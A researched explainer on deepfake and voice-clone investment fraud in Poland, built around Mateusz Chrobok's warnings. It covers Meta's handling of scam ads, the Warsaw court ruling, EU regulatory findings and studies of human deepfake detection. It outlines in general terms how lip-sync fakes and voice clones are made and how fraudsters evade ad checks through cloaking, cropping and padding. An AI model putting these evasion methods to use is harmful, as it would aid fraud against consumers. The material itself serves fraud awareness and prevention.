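# Mateusz Chrobok on deepfakes, voice cloning and AI-enabled fraud in Poland

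## Who is Mateusz Chrobok, and how does AI-enabled fraud work in Poland?

Mateusz Chrobok is a Polish security specialist who explains online fraud, privacy and artificial intelligence to a general audience, mainly on YouTube. Some of the fraud he discusses uses deepfakes, which are images, recordings or videos made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. In Poland, deepfakes often appear in paid ads that lead to fraudulent investment schemes. Many of these ads show a public figure.

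Chrobok worked in fraud prevention before teaching became his main business. In 2024 he was Head of Fraud Intelligence at the fraud-prevention company Nethone and Security Officer at Air Space Intelligence, which makes software for airlines, according to *Mateusz Chrobok*, a speaker biography from the Polish technology conference Infoshare. Since 2021 he had also been building MC Media, which produces explainer videos and webinars about complicated products. His YouTube channel had over 110,000 subscribers. Infoshare's 2026 biography, also titled *Mateusz Chrobok*, gives his audience as over 170,000 and mentions neither Nethone nor Air Space Intelligence. It describes him as head of several businesses, creator of the educational platform uczmnie.pl (roughly "teach me") and co-creator of the aidevs.pl course.

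In December 2025 Chrobok's podcast feed carried episodes in both Polish and English, on subjects from a flaw in web software to the EU's plans for scanning private messages. Several of the longer explainers end with a chapter of advice called "What To Do And How To Live?". A Christmas message came from "Mateusz and the uczmnie.pl team". Chrobok therefore has a commercial interest in the subject, since people who worry about security and AI are more likely to pay for courses on them. This is a reason to check the warnings against other evidence, though it doesn't make any particular warning wrong. Press readers may not know about this interest. Wirtualnemedia.pl's *Ziewanie jako metoda obrony przed deepfake'ami. Ekspert wyjaśnia* (2026), which relays an interview with the Polish Press Agency (PAP), presents Chrobok simply as a cybersecurity expert speaking at a congress in Białystok.

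### Making a false face and voice

The videos in these ads are often lip-sync deepfakes, real footage in which software has altered a person's mouth movements to match a false soundtrack. The forger takes a genuine clip, such as a speech or an interview, and produces new audio in the speaker's voice. A model then redraws the area around the mouth, frame by frame, to fit the new audio. The eyes, hands and background can stay as the camera recorded them, so the result may look natural at a glance. The errors tend to appear around the lips. In *Jak dobrym kłamcą jest AI?*, a slide deck from NASK, Poland's state research institute for networks and security, Bartuzi-Trokielewicz, Ołowski and colleagues list lips out of step with the speech, blurring around the mouth, and missing or smeared teeth. NASK told TVP World that forgers add visual noise and spots to hide the flaws and confuse automatic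 detectors.

A forger can clone a voice in two ways. In text-to-speech, the forger types a script and a model reads it aloud in the target's voice, learned from sample recordings. In speech-to-speech, a person performs the script, and the model keeps the words and delivery, including intonation and emotion, but replaces the performer's voice with the target's. Gajewska, Martinek and colleagues (2025) call this second method voice conversion in *Voice synthesis in Polish and English*.

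NASK's figures for how much recorded speech each voice-cloning method needs fell sharply between March and May 2024. The March slides give one minute for text-to-speech and seven minutes for speech-to-speech. In May, Polskie Radio's *Growing threat of deepfake scams involving prominent figures* (2024) reported a few seconds and about one minute respectively, citing Ewelina Bartuzi-Trokielewicz, who heads NASK's deepfake analysis team and also worked on the slides. Two months is a short time for such a large improvement, so the two sets of figures may assume different standards for a convincing copy. Both are now more than two years old. The difference matters mostly for private people who have posted only a short video, since politicians often have hours of speeches online.

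In one example, a fake video that circulated in the winter of 2025–26 shows President Karol Nawrocki announcing the last chance to join a government programme called "Bitcoin Trader AI". In the Euronews fact-check *Is Poland's president promoting a bitcoin platform?*, Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2026) traced the footage to a real video from November 2025 in which the president defended his use of the veto. The mouth movements and the voice did not match the original. Radio Kraków described a version that asked viewers to pay in 1,000 zł and found pieces of two real speeches in it, one from November and one from June. It said the November speech was about judicial nominations, not the veto, so more than one cut was probably in circulation.

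### From the ad to the last payment

The video is only the first step in the fraud. CERT Polska's *Ad fraud on large online platforms* (2024), an analysis by NASK's incident response team, describes the later steps based on the team's own monitoring. Wojciech Młynarski, a doctoral student and security consultant, went through much of the process himself for *Mechanizm internetowego oszustwa inwestycyjnego, czyli jak stracić pieniądze w kilku prostych krokach* (2025), a study in the quarterly of Poland's police academy. Between October 2024 and February 2025, he collected Facebook ads that showed at least one of nine warning signs, including promises of instant profit and the use of a celebrity's image with a sensational headline. He followed the links in an isolated test environment, left contact details and waited for a call.

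Młynarski found 46 different ads. Only three were deepfake videos, all showing the president of Poland's central bank, and the other 43 combined pictures and text. Facebook's algorithm selected the ads he saw, so this is not a random sample, but it suggests that fake investment ads don't need deepfakes. CERT Polska found that, to shock people into clicking, fraudsters also use images altered to show celebrities beaten, naked or in hospital.

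Thirty of the 46 ads led straight to a contact form. The other 16 went first to a page meant to make the offer believable, usually an imitation of a news site. Młynarski thought these pages were poorly made. One article used a picture of the television traveller Wojciech Cejrowski under the name of another presenter, Kuba Wojewódzki. The forms asked for a name, an email address and a telephone number. Searching for the platform's name may not make someone any safer, because CERT Polska found fake reviews high in Google's results and deepfake reviews on YouTube. Fraudsters also use "cloaking", which opens a harmless page if a visitor's browser or internet address suggests an analyst or a platform's checking software.

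The people who place the ads don't have to build any of this themselves. *Schematy i metody oszustw inwestycyjnych*, a report by Paciorek published by the financial regulator KNF, describes the affiliate networks behind the ads. A recruit picks a ready-made campaign, such as one that misuses the name of the Baltic Pipe gas pipeline, sets the country and language, and receives a link to advertise. The network offers three web domains in case the authorities block one. Other software supplies finished pages that imitate Polish news sites such as onet.pl. The network pays the recruit for each victim who deposits more than $250 (very roughly 1,000 zł).

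Job advertisements that Paciorek collected on Telegram show a similar division of labour in the call centres. Sales staff earn more for bringing in more first deposits, while "retention" staff take a percentage of the month's results. This partly explains why callers first make a modest request and later a series of much larger ones.

Młynarski received 20 calls, which came between about 20 minutes and more than two months after he filled in a form. He could not always tell which ad had prompted which call. The callers spoke Polish with a strong foreign accent and struggled with questions outside their script. They asked about his job, age, income and loans, and whether anyone close to him worked in finance. They then delivered a monologue, lasting tens of minutes, about passive income, guaranteed profit and a platform that uses artificial intelligence.

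Młynarski followed up with two of these "brokers". The first sent him details of an account at a Polish bank over WhatsApp and told him to pay at a post office or a chain store, not at the bank's counter. Młynarski thinks this was probably because bank clerks are more alert. The second claimed to work for the oil company Orlen, quoted a licence number that did not exist and offered a "realistic" 10% profit a day. When Młynarski told him that the bank had refused the payment as a likely fraud, the broker replied that banks want people to stay poor so that they borrow more.

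Młynarski then convinced the adviser that the money had gone through, although it had not. The trading platform still displayed the full sum, converted into dollars, plus a $50 welcome bonus. The fraudsters had simply entered the balance themselves. Next the adviser demanded a scan of both sides of Młynarski's identity card. When he refused, he received three days of calls that alternated between concern ("has someone frightened you?") and reproach. When he said that his daughter had arrived, the adviser ended the call and did not try again until the next day.

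Młynarski's model of the fraud has eight stages: the ad, the offer, the form, the call, the payment details, the identity document, fictitious trading and the fraudsters' disappearance. He paid nothing, so he observed only the first six stages and took the last two from victims' accounts. He also treats the finding that all 46 ads led to data-harvesting pages as proof that his warning signs work. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a page counted as data-harvesting if it merely failed data-protection standards, and the study had no comparison group of legitimate ads.

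Lewandowski (2026), in *Oszustwo w internecie. Reklama z politykami kosztowała fortunę*, describes a police case from Zielona Góra in which an elderly woman saw an ad with photographs of well-known politicians and called the number on it. She first paid 1,000 zł. A supposed adviser then had her install a program from a link and pay another 25,000 zł. Over several months, callers kept promising that she could soon collect her profits, and her payments reached a total of almost 290,000 zł. When she tried to withdraw the money, the adviser stopped answering and the messages vanished. The police also found that someone had gained access to her bank account and was moving large sums through it, possibly from other victims. The report mentions only photographs, so the case may not have involved a deepfake.

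CERT Polska knows of victims who lost over a million złoty, and some must also repay loans that the criminals took out in their names.

### Whose faces the fraudsters use

NASK's *Lista osób, których wizerunek przestępcy wykorzystali w oszustwach deepfake* (2024) has 121 numbered entries for people whose images fraudsters used in deepfakes aimed at Polish users of Facebook, TikTok, X and YouTube between the start of 2024 and 12 July of that year. Journalists account for 39 entries and politicians for 26, which Polskie Radio reported as 32 and 21 percent. The list also includes 13 entrepreneurs, nine members of the clergy and five doctors. Iga Świątek, the tennis player, is on it, as are Donald Tusk and Elon Musk. The large number of journalists is consistent with NASK's observation that forgers often place the fake in a television news template.

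NASK's list is now out of date, as it includes Andrzej Duda, then president, but not Nawrocki. Fraudsters have used Nawrocki's image since he took office in August 2025. Others followed the Bitcoin Trader AI clip, and in August 2026 Wprost's *Brzoska pokazał „fałszywego Nawrockiego”. „Nowy dzień i nowy scam”* (2026) described a Facebook ad in which a fake Nawrocki promised 4,000 zł the same evening to anyone who registered within a few hours, and up to 120,000 zł by the end of the month. The ad came with invented comments from participants and counters showing rising payouts. Rafał Brzoska, who heads the parcel company InPost and is himself on NASK's list, publicised the ad as part of a dispute with Facebook's owner, Meta.

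### What the Polish figures count

Official figures show a lot of fraud in Poland but give little information on how much of it involves AI. Standerski (2026), a secretary of state at the digital ministry, told parliament in a reply to a question that there were 97,995 computer fraud incidents in 2024 and 253,238 in 2025. In 2025 KNF's incident response team, CSIRT KNF, also reported 41,751 dangerous domains for blocking, over 96% of them connected with fake investments. The pace has since risen. Money.pl's *W Polsce to plaga. Alarmują ws. reklam. "Nie dajcie się oszukać"* (2026) gives over 17,600 domains for July 2026 alone, along with almost 1,700 fake investment ads. These numbers depend on how hard the authorities look and how readily people report fraud, so they cannot show exactly how fast the fraud itself is growing.

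Losses are even harder to total. Młynarski points out that the criminal-law categories are too broad to isolate investment fraud, and that the central bank's payment data exclude cryptocurrencies and services such as Revolut.

None of the incident or domain counts separates AI-made fraud from the rest. Standerski says the ministry keeps no statistics on deepfake fraud alone and records such cases under the general category of computer fraud. He roughly estimates that campaigns could produce more than 160,000 fraudulent items with synthetic or manipulated content a year if they kept up the intensity of their busiest periods. This estimate counts pieces of material, not victims, and includes synthetic ads that impersonate nobody.

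## Is Chrobok right that Facebook protects scammers?

In *The scammer is always right*, a podcast episode released on 25 May, Chrobok (2025) accused Facebook of protecting the fraudsters who use it. He wrote in the show notes that Facebook should be charged with "participating in an organized criminal group" and that he wasn't exaggerating. He then admitted that "organized" might be "a bit of a stretch", but maintained that the rest was true.

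The notes contain little of the argument behind this accusation. They link to an EU page on very large online platforms and to three articles about scams, none of them a Polish case. One article is about cryptocurrency fraudsters on Facebook who posed as Tesla, Amazon and Facebook, and another is about Facebook and Instagram ads that used Elon Musk's face. The third is about fake giveaways of SpaceX and Tesla stock that reached people by email, so it isn't evidence about Facebook.

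Chrobok's charge could mean that Meta, Facebook's owner, fails to remove reported fraud, earns money from fraud, or is legally responsible for it. There is good evidence that Meta has left up much of the reported fraud and has earned money from fraudulent ads. Its legal responsibility is less settled. A Polish court has taken a provisional view against Meta in a civil case, but that is much weaker than a finding that Meta belongs to a criminal group.

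### What happens when people report an ad

Between January and November 2024, CERT Polska used an ordinary Facebook account to report 122 ads that it considered fraudulent. Facebook removed ten of them. It closed 106 reports (87%) with the message "We did not remove the ad" and did not answer the other six. CERT Polska chose the ads itself, so this isn't a removal rate for all fraud on Facebook. But specialists picked these ads, and ordinary users' reports are unlikely to succeed more often.

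Some of the 106 ads may have been removed anyway. CERT Polska (2025) describes a page called Gwen Erasmus, which Meta eventually removed for publishing fraudulent ads. Reports from an ordinary account about related ads still went unresolved. The team suspected that technical errors might explain some of the negative replies.

Even a successful report can come too late. Facebook often took seven days to close a report, while the ads were usually online for only several hours at a time. In phishing campaigns, more than half of the victims hand over their data within the first hour.

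Fraudsters also work hard to get past Meta's checks. Besides cloaking, they upload several versions of the same ad, hide the real ad inside a larger picture that Facebook's tool then crops, or pad a short video to half an hour with a still image. They can display a trusted address such as gazeta.pl on an ad that leads somewhere else. Meta bears more of the blame for this last trick, because its tool let advertisers choose the displayed address without checking that it was related to the real one.

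In December 2024 CERT Polska (2024) asked Meta for five changes:

- better detection of fraud in Polish
- more Polish-speaking moderators
- blocks on accounts that repeatedly publish fraud
- use of CERT Polska's Warning List of dangerous domains
- a more reliable Ad Library, Meta's public archive of ads

By March 2025 Meta had refused to block links automatically using the Warning List. It planned no changes to the archive, where ads could take up to 24 hours to appear, and gave no specific answer about moderators. But it gave CERT Polska a form for priority reports and announced a global list of dangerous domains, possibly drawing on the Polish one, to help its moderators. Meta also said that accounts face restrictions only after repeated violations. CERT Polska thought this reasonable for ordinary users, but not for pages created purely to deceive.

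Meta's main new measure was face recognition, which it introduced in the EU in March 2025 to find the faces of public figures in fraudulent ads. Public figures have to opt in, partly because the law requires consent to the use of biometric data. CERT Polska called the measure a step in the right direction, but expected fraudsters to switch to the faces of people who had not registered. Fraudsters could also leave out faces, as many ads already did by naming only a fake platform such as "Immediate Edge".

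Reports from public institutions get better results, though Meta still doesn't act on many of them. NASK's Disinformation Analysis Center, which has a dedicated tool for reporting content to Meta, sent 9,094 reports in 2025, according to XYZ.pl's *When automation fails*. Meta removed the material in 3,607 cases (40%) and took a lesser step, such as adding a label, in 762. It rejected or ignored the other 4,725 (52%). These reports cover disinformation as well as fraudulent ads, so the percentages aren't directly comparable with those from CERT Polska's test.

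They also need comparing with figures for other platforms. *Reakcja platform społecznościowych na zgłoszenia w 2025 roku* (Kaczmarczyk, Popadiak and colleagues, 2026) counts 46,511 reports from the same NASK centre to all platforms. Meta received about a fifth of them but accounted for half of the rejections and about two-thirds of the outright removals. Other platforms mostly took steps classed as lesser, which include suspending accounts, and many of those accounts belonged to two large disinformation campaigns. Meta's record is poor, but these figures don't show that it handles fraudulent ads worse than its competitors.

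In January 2026, XYZ.pl reported a deepfake ad to Meta in two ways. The ad appeared to show the businessman Sebastian Kulczyk promoting an investment platform from XYZ.pl's studio. Meta removed it quickly after the newsroom contacted Meta's staff, but the newsroom got an automated reply that the ad met Meta's standards when it used the ordinary "report" button.

Meta told XYZ.pl that it takes institutions' reports seriously. It said user reports of scam ads had fallen by more than half in 15 months, and reports of scam ads using celebrities had fallen by 22% in the first half of 2025. These figures are worldwide, and reports may have fallen because there was less fraud or because users had less faith in reporting. Karol Bojke of CERT Polska saw no downward trend in Poland.

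Meta's removal figures have since grown. ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026) reports Meta's claim that it took down 159 million scam ads and 16 million accounts linked to criminal scams in a year. *Facebook może zapłacić nawet 12 mld euro kary* (Tokarz, 2026) adds Meta's statement that it removed 92% of the ads before anyone reported them. But that percentage covers only the ads Meta removed, not the ones it missed. It would also rise if Meta wrongly rejected users' reports, a problem CERT Polska had already raised about Meta's similar statistics on fake accounts.

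Some of Meta's internal documents support the critics. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints Horwitz's November 2025 story about a large collection of them. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that Facebook and Instagram users filed about 100,000 valid reports of fraudsters messaging them each week. Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these reports.

In another case, police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, and Meta's staff decided that only 23% broke its rules. According to an internal presentation, the rest violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". This suggests that Meta rejects some scam reports because its rules don't cover them, and more moderators wouldn't change that.

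### What Meta earns from fraudulent ads

The same documents are the best evidence of how much Meta earns from scam ads. In late 2024 Meta projected that about 10% of its revenue for the year, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. That total includes ads for illegal casinos and banned medical products as well as fraud. A narrower estimate put annual revenue from "higher risk" scam ads, those with clear signs of fraud, at about $7 billion. Meta estimated it showed users 15 billion of these ads a day.

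Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said the true number was lower but would not give an updated one. Meta clearly earned money from fraudulent ads, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

Any company that sells ads will sometimes sell them to criminals, so earning money from fraud doesn't show that Meta protects it. The documents about enforcement matter more to Chrobok's charge. Meta bans an advertiser only if its systems estimate at least a 95% chance that the advertiser is a fraudster. Suspicious advertisers below that threshold have to pay more to win Meta's ad auctions. Meta says that the higher prices are meant to make these advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. If so, the policy wasn't a way to make more money from fraud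 overall, but it did allow Meta to keep selling ads to people it thought were probably criminals.

Meta gave advertisers who spent more greater leeway. It blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for promoting financial fraud, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes and stay active.

The team that vetted suspicious advertisers also had a limit, according to a February 2025 document. In the first half of that year, its actions could not cost Meta more than 0.15% of total revenue, or about $135 million. Stone said this figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Even so, such a limit would cover all the revenue in question only if the 10% estimate were more than 60 times too high.

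Meta's business with Chinese advertisers, which Horwitz and Tham described in December 2025, is the clearest sign that the company could have done more. Meta calculated that 19% of its advertising revenue from China came from scams and other banned content. A special team cut this to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen again to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams worldwide.

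Meta planned to gradually reduce the share of its revenue from scams and other banned ads, from 10.1% in 2024 to 5.8% in 2027, so "tolerates" describes its behaviour better than "protects". The Reuters stories support part of Chrobok's accusation, but he made it more than five months before Reuters published the first one, so they can't have been his evidence.

### The Warsaw ruling and the criminal charge

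Rafał Brzoska and his wife Omenaa Mensah, a former television presenter, sued Meta in 2024 over fraudulent ads that used their likenesses. One ad claimed that someone had assaulted Mensah. In another, a deepfake of Brzoska explained how he supposedly made money from investments. A Warsaw court banned such ads while the case continued, and Meta appealed.

Meta relied on the hosting exemption in the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on the duties of online platforms. This exemption frees a platform from liability for users' content until it knows the content is illegal. Meta argued that it only provides the infrastructure on which others publish.

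The Court of Appeal in Warsaw rejected this argument on 27 March 2026. In its written reasons, quoted in XYZ.pl's *A Warsaw judgment with global implications for Meta’s advertising model*, the court noted that Meta decides whether to accept an ad, can see it before publication, takes payment, and supplies the tools that aim it at a suitable audience. It concluded that Meta's role in advertising is "conscious, active and directed at generating financial gain". The court's reasoning depends on Meta's part in selling and distributing ads, so it wouldn't automatically apply to an unpaid post by an ordinary user.

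The court also thought it plausible that Meta actually knew about the illegal content. Brzoska and Mensah had reported ads, and Meta had removed only some of them, so it had reason to know that equivalent material was still online. Meta said its tools could not identify all such material. The court doubted this, since Meta uses AI to improve its platforms.

Despite this reasoning, the couple won only part of the appeal. The court upheld the temporary ban for Mensah but set it aside for Brzoska, because its wording was so broad that Meta might have had to filter whole categories of content, including ordinary posts by businesses. The couple's lawyer said he would file a narrower request.

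The court ruled only on temporary protection, for which Brzoska and Mensah had to make a plausible case but not prove it. The final judgment on apologies, damages and Meta's liability is still to come. Reuters' *Poland urges EU to fine Meta €250 million for scams*, which dates the ruling to April, therefore goes too far when it describes it as a decision that Meta is responsible for the ads on its platforms. XYZ.pl, which discloses that a fund owned by the couple is one of its investors, also goes too far when it writes that the court "held Meta liable".

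Even if the couple won their civil case completely, that would not make Meta a criminal, because the case is about whether the ads violated their rights and what Meta must do about it. Article 258 of Poland's Criminal Code makes it a crime to take part in an organised group or association that aims to commit crimes. A prosecutor would have to show that particular people at Meta knowingly joined such a group. Selling ads to fraudsters, even carelessly, isn't enough. Chrobok's concession about the word "organized" therefore weakens his claim more than he suggests, because organisation is part of the offence he names.

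Aiding fraud would be a more natural accusation. It also requires intent, but under Polish law, foreseeing that a crime may happen and accepting it can count as intent. The documents about likely fraudsters who could still buy ads would be relevant here. But neither the Warsaw court nor the European Commission has accused Meta of a crime.

### The fine request and the Commission's findings

Brzoska renewed his campaign in August 2026 after a fake picture on Facebook showed police handcuffing him at home. By late August, nearly 91,000 people had signed his petition to fine platforms 150% of their revenue from scam ads, according to Notes from Poland (2026), an English-language news site.

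The government took up the issue the same month. *Poland has asked the European Commission to fine Meta €250M* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government first gave Meta seven days to answer nine questions. Krzysztof Gawkowski, the digital affairs minister, then wrote to the European Commission on 26 August and announced the next day that he had requested a fine of €250 million. According to *Meta should be fined €250m for Facebook scam ads* (Lauwereys, 2026), Gawkowski's letter lists six alleged violations of the DSA.

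Gawkowski relied heavily on CERT Polska's test of 122 ads. By then the test was 21 months old, so it could not show how Meta was handling reports in 2026. Meta replied that it "does not seek to profit from" fraudulent ads. It said it had removed 137,000 ads and 380,000 other pieces of content in Poland between July 2025 and June 2026 for breaking its rules on fraud, most of them before users reported them. XYZ.pl had earlier asked Meta for Polish data without success. Gawkowski published Meta's letter containing the new figures, although the company had wanted to keep parts of it confidential.

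The Commission had been investigating Meta since April 2024. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* describes an earlier finding that Meta's tools for reporting illegal content fell short of the law. PPC Land's *EU finds TikTok and Meta in breach of Digital Services Act* (2025) dates that finding to 24 October 2025.

On 3 December 2026, the European Commission said that millions of scam ads had generated billions of views in the EU (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It preliminarily found that Meta had not properly assessed the risk, including from AI-made ads that impersonate public figures, or taken effective measures against it. It also found that Meta's methods for detecting fake accounts that post scam ads in bulk were inadequate, as were its tools for users to report them.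 The case concerns Meta's duty to assess and reduce risks across its platforms, so it doesn't depend on whether Meta is liable for any particular ad.

According to Tokarz's headline, Poland played a part in the case, but the Commission's announcement doesn't mention Poland. The Commission lists complaints from the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators among its evidence. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, says in *Meta fails to effectively tackle scams as EU Commission confirms consumer concerns* (2026) that it also supplied evidence. BEUC found that Meta rejected nearly 43% of the ads that consumer groups flagged as illegal. It wants the Commission to investigate TikTok and Google too.

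Meta rejects the findings, which are not final. It can now examine the Commission's file and reply in writing. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Meta's revenue was over $200 billion in 2025, so the maximum fine would be more than $12 billion. Fines under the DSA have been much smaller so far. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 and the shopping platform Temu €200 million in May 2026, according to PPC Land.

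Poland's proposed €250 million would exceed both, but it might not change Meta's behaviour much. If the internal estimate of $7 billion a year is roughly right, Meta would earn €250 million from higher-risk scam ads in about 15 days. According to an internal document from November 2024, revenue from the legally riskiest scam ads almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement.

### Would identity checks on advertisers help?

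The Commission suggests that Meta find out who is behind the ads it shows, for example by verifying advertisers. Two Polish social media experts, Wojtek Kardyś and Dagmara Pakulska, told XYZ.pl that they also want stricter checks, and Pakulska wants especially strict ones for financial services. CERT Polska's five demands do not include identity checks. Chrobok proposes no remedy in his show notes.

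Fraudsters set up pages that exist only to run ads, and abandon them when Meta reacts. Having to prove an identity for each new page would make this slower and more expensive, and would give the police a name to start from. It might also stop some impersonation. In April 2025 Meta's staff found that someone had used an account impersonating Canada's prime minister to buy $250,000 of cryptocurrency scam ads, and noted that "Current policies would not flag this account!" Stone said that Meta removed the ads for other reasons.

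Meta says it already verifies advertisers, so the value of identity checks depends largely on how many it checks and how strictly. The Commission doesn't estimate how much fraud better checks would prevent. Fraudsters could get around them with stolen documents or hijacked accounts. The affiliate networks that Paciorek described also pay recruits to place ads, and some could presumably pass a check under their own names. A verified name also wouldn't help much if Meta let an advertiser collect hundreds of strikes. Identity checks would probably work best alongside automatic blocking of links to domains on the Warning List. Meta refused this measure, which doesn't depend on knowing who bought the ad.

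## Why does Chrobok tell people to judge the request and not the recording?

Chrobok advises people to skip any message that pushes them to invest or pay, whether or not it is a deepfake. He told PAP this in September 2026 at REINFO, a new information security congress in Białystok.

According to Wirtualnemedia.pl, Chrobok gives this advice because no method recognises a deepfake with certainty. He said people's best protection at present is that the fakes are imperfect. He would also skip a message if something about the person's speech or behaviour seemed wrong.

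Chrobok therefore still sees some value in looking for flaws. In the fake video of President Nawrocki promoting "Bitcoin Trader AI", Radio Kraków noticed that the sound cut out completely whenever the president stopped talking, with no breathing or background noise. But a forger can fix this by adding noise, so a recording without obvious flaws may still be fake. The request is easier to judge, and the fraudster can't remove it without giving up the money. Judging the request also works against fraud that involves no deepfake, such as the many fake investment ads that use only pictures and text.

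### How well do people spot fakes?

Studies from 2025 and 2026 support Chrobok's claim that detection is never certain, though in most of them people did better than chance.

In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed people silent five-second clips of one person speaking, for example at a press briefing or in a studio interview. The fakes came from seven recent video generators. Viewers spotted 52.6% of the fakes, and they wrongly called 24.0% of the real videos fake. Random guessing would have made those two rates equal, so the paper is too pessimistic when it calls the 52.6% near chance. Still, viewers missed almost half of the fakes.

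Those fakes were entirely synthetic, while many Polish ads use real footage with altered lips. Viewers spotted more of the fakes, 74.5% and 69.8%, in two other collections that include face swaps and lip-sync deepfakes. The current ads may therefore be easier to spot than the newest synthetic video, at least until fraudsters change their tools.

A famous face may make people less careful. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), participants correctly judged only 23% of deepfake videos of familiar people. They rejected 10% of the genuine clips of familiar people, compared with 28% for unfamiliar ones, so they seem to have trusted familiar faces more. Fake investment ads depend on this kind of trust. The study had only 24 participants, so the exact figures are unreliable.

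*From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence in favour of looking for flaws. The researchers tested 524 people on still images of faces from five generators and trained them to notice typical errors. Accuracy depended heavily on the generator, and images from newer generators were not always harder to detect. Training helped in most conditions, and the 342 people who returned five months later had not become significantly worse.

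However, people have to learn to look for the right flaws. Guo and colleagues found malformed teeth in images from all three of the older generators, but in none of the 100 images they examined from each of the two newest, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-5. Someone who had learned to check the teeth could find nothing wrong and mistake a fake picture for a real one. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, also found that people with exceptional face recognition skills did better than ordinary observers, but most people don't have those skills.

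In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 American speakers with the commercial service ElevenLabs. About 300 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, they judged them to be the same person about 80% of the time. The typical listener made that judgment for only 11% of pairs of different people with similar voices, so listeners weren't just saying yes to everything.

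Another 300 listeners judged whether single clips were real or AI-generated, and correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. Barrington and colleagues found that longer and unscripted clips were easier to judge. The average clip lasted about five seconds, so a voice on a long phone call might be easier to judge.

Müller and Choong (2026) ran a larger test as an online game in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*. In it, 1,768 people judged clips that included fakes from 138 voice systems. Players spotted 71.2% of the fakes, almost the same as the 72.9% in a similar study from 2021. They spotted only 61.3% of the fakes from commercial services, which are also easy for fraudsters to use.

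The players' trust in real speech had fallen much more. They recognised 64.1% of the genuine recordings, down from 72.7%. Some of these recordings come from collections published after 2021, so the change may partly reflect different material. But a listener who mistakes more than a third of genuine clips for fakes could hang up on a relative who needs help.

The listeners who had to tell real voices from fake ones knew that some might be fake, but fraud victims usually don't know to expect a fake voice. In *When Your Clone Calls*, Šlerka (2026) quotes Kamil Malinka of Brno University of Technology as saying that people's ability to recognise deepfakes falls to virtually zero when nobody has warned them. The article gives no details of the research behind this, but the general point is plausible, since few people answer the phone wondering whether the caller is a machine.

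Software can do better, but it also makes mistakes. Müller and Choong's detector was right 94.5% of the time. If it had the same error rate on ordinary phone calls, and one call in 1,000 were fake, out of 100,000 calls it would catch about 94 of the 100 fakes and wrongly flag about 5,500 real calls. Detectors can also fail on unfamiliar fakes. Shykula and colleagues measured how often nine video detectors would rate a random fake as more suspicious than a random real video, so guessing would score 50%. The detectors scored between 76% and 94% on a collection of face swaps and talking faces, but between 44% and 70% on the new synthetic clips.

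### Does the law require a label on everything made with AI?

Chrobok told PAP that the law requires labels on all AI-generated content, but that some of it has none. He is right about the missing labels, but his description of the law is too broad. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act gives different duties to the companies that provide AI tools and to the people who use them.

Providers of tools that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a form that other software can detect. Viewers may not see this mark unless a platform reads it and displays a notice. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial, unless the use is purely personal and non-professional. The same duty applies to text only if it informs the public on matters of public interest, and it doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility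 for it.

The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for these duties, and a 2026 amendment changed parts of its timetable. The exact dates make little difference to fraud, because labelling a fake president as AI-generated would ruin the deception, and someone already risking prison for fraud has little reason to worry about a missing label.

The marks that providers add are harder to avoid, but Barrington and colleagues point out that fraudsters would move to voice generators that don't add them. Labels may even help fraudsters if people start to assume that anything without one is real. *#Halo! Tu cyberbezpieczny Senior! Nie zadzierAI ze mną*, a NASK booklet for older people (Frankiewicz and Adamczyk, 2026), shows what an "AI generated" label looks like on Facebook and then warns that much artificial content doesn't carry one.

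### What if the caller sounds like a relative?

Chrobok's advice needs a change when the request seems to come from someone close. People can skip an investment ad without harm, but ignoring a daughter who has really had an accident could be terrible, so the listener has to check the request another way. This extends Chrobok's rule, because in the PAP interview he discusses fakes on online video calls but doesn't mention phone calls in a cloned voice.

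A leaflet from UODO, Poland's data protection office, shows a call in which "Zosia" says, "Mum! I urgently need a BLIK!" and the mother replies that she is already sending it. BLIK is a Polish mobile payment system that lets people pay or withdraw cash with a code from a banking app. Dobreprogramy's *Era deepfake'ów. Dlaczego nie można już ufać własnym oczom?* (2026) describes a similar update to the "grandchild method", an old Polish fraud in which a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble. In the new version, the caller uses a clone of the grandchild's voice to report an accident and an arrest. Both examples are hypothetical.

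Šlerka describes a real case from the United States. In July 2025 Sharon Brightwell's phone showed her daughter's number, and she heard what sounded like her daughter stammering that she had hit a pregnant woman with her car. A man claiming to be the daughter's lawyer then took over and said she needed $15,000 for bail. Brightwell withdrew the cash and handed it in a box to the lawyer's supposed assistant.

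The voice and the number on the screen both supported the story. The request was more suspicious, because Brightwell had to find a large sum quickly and give it to a stranger in cash. *Oszustwa finansowe i wyłudzenia w internecie z wykorzystaniem sztucznej inteligencji* (2025), a leaflet by the European Banking Authority and its counterparts for insurance and securities markets, lists urgent requests for money, including those from someone posing as a relative, as a warning sign. It advises people to hang up and contact the relative on a number they already know. UODO also recommends contacting the person directly.

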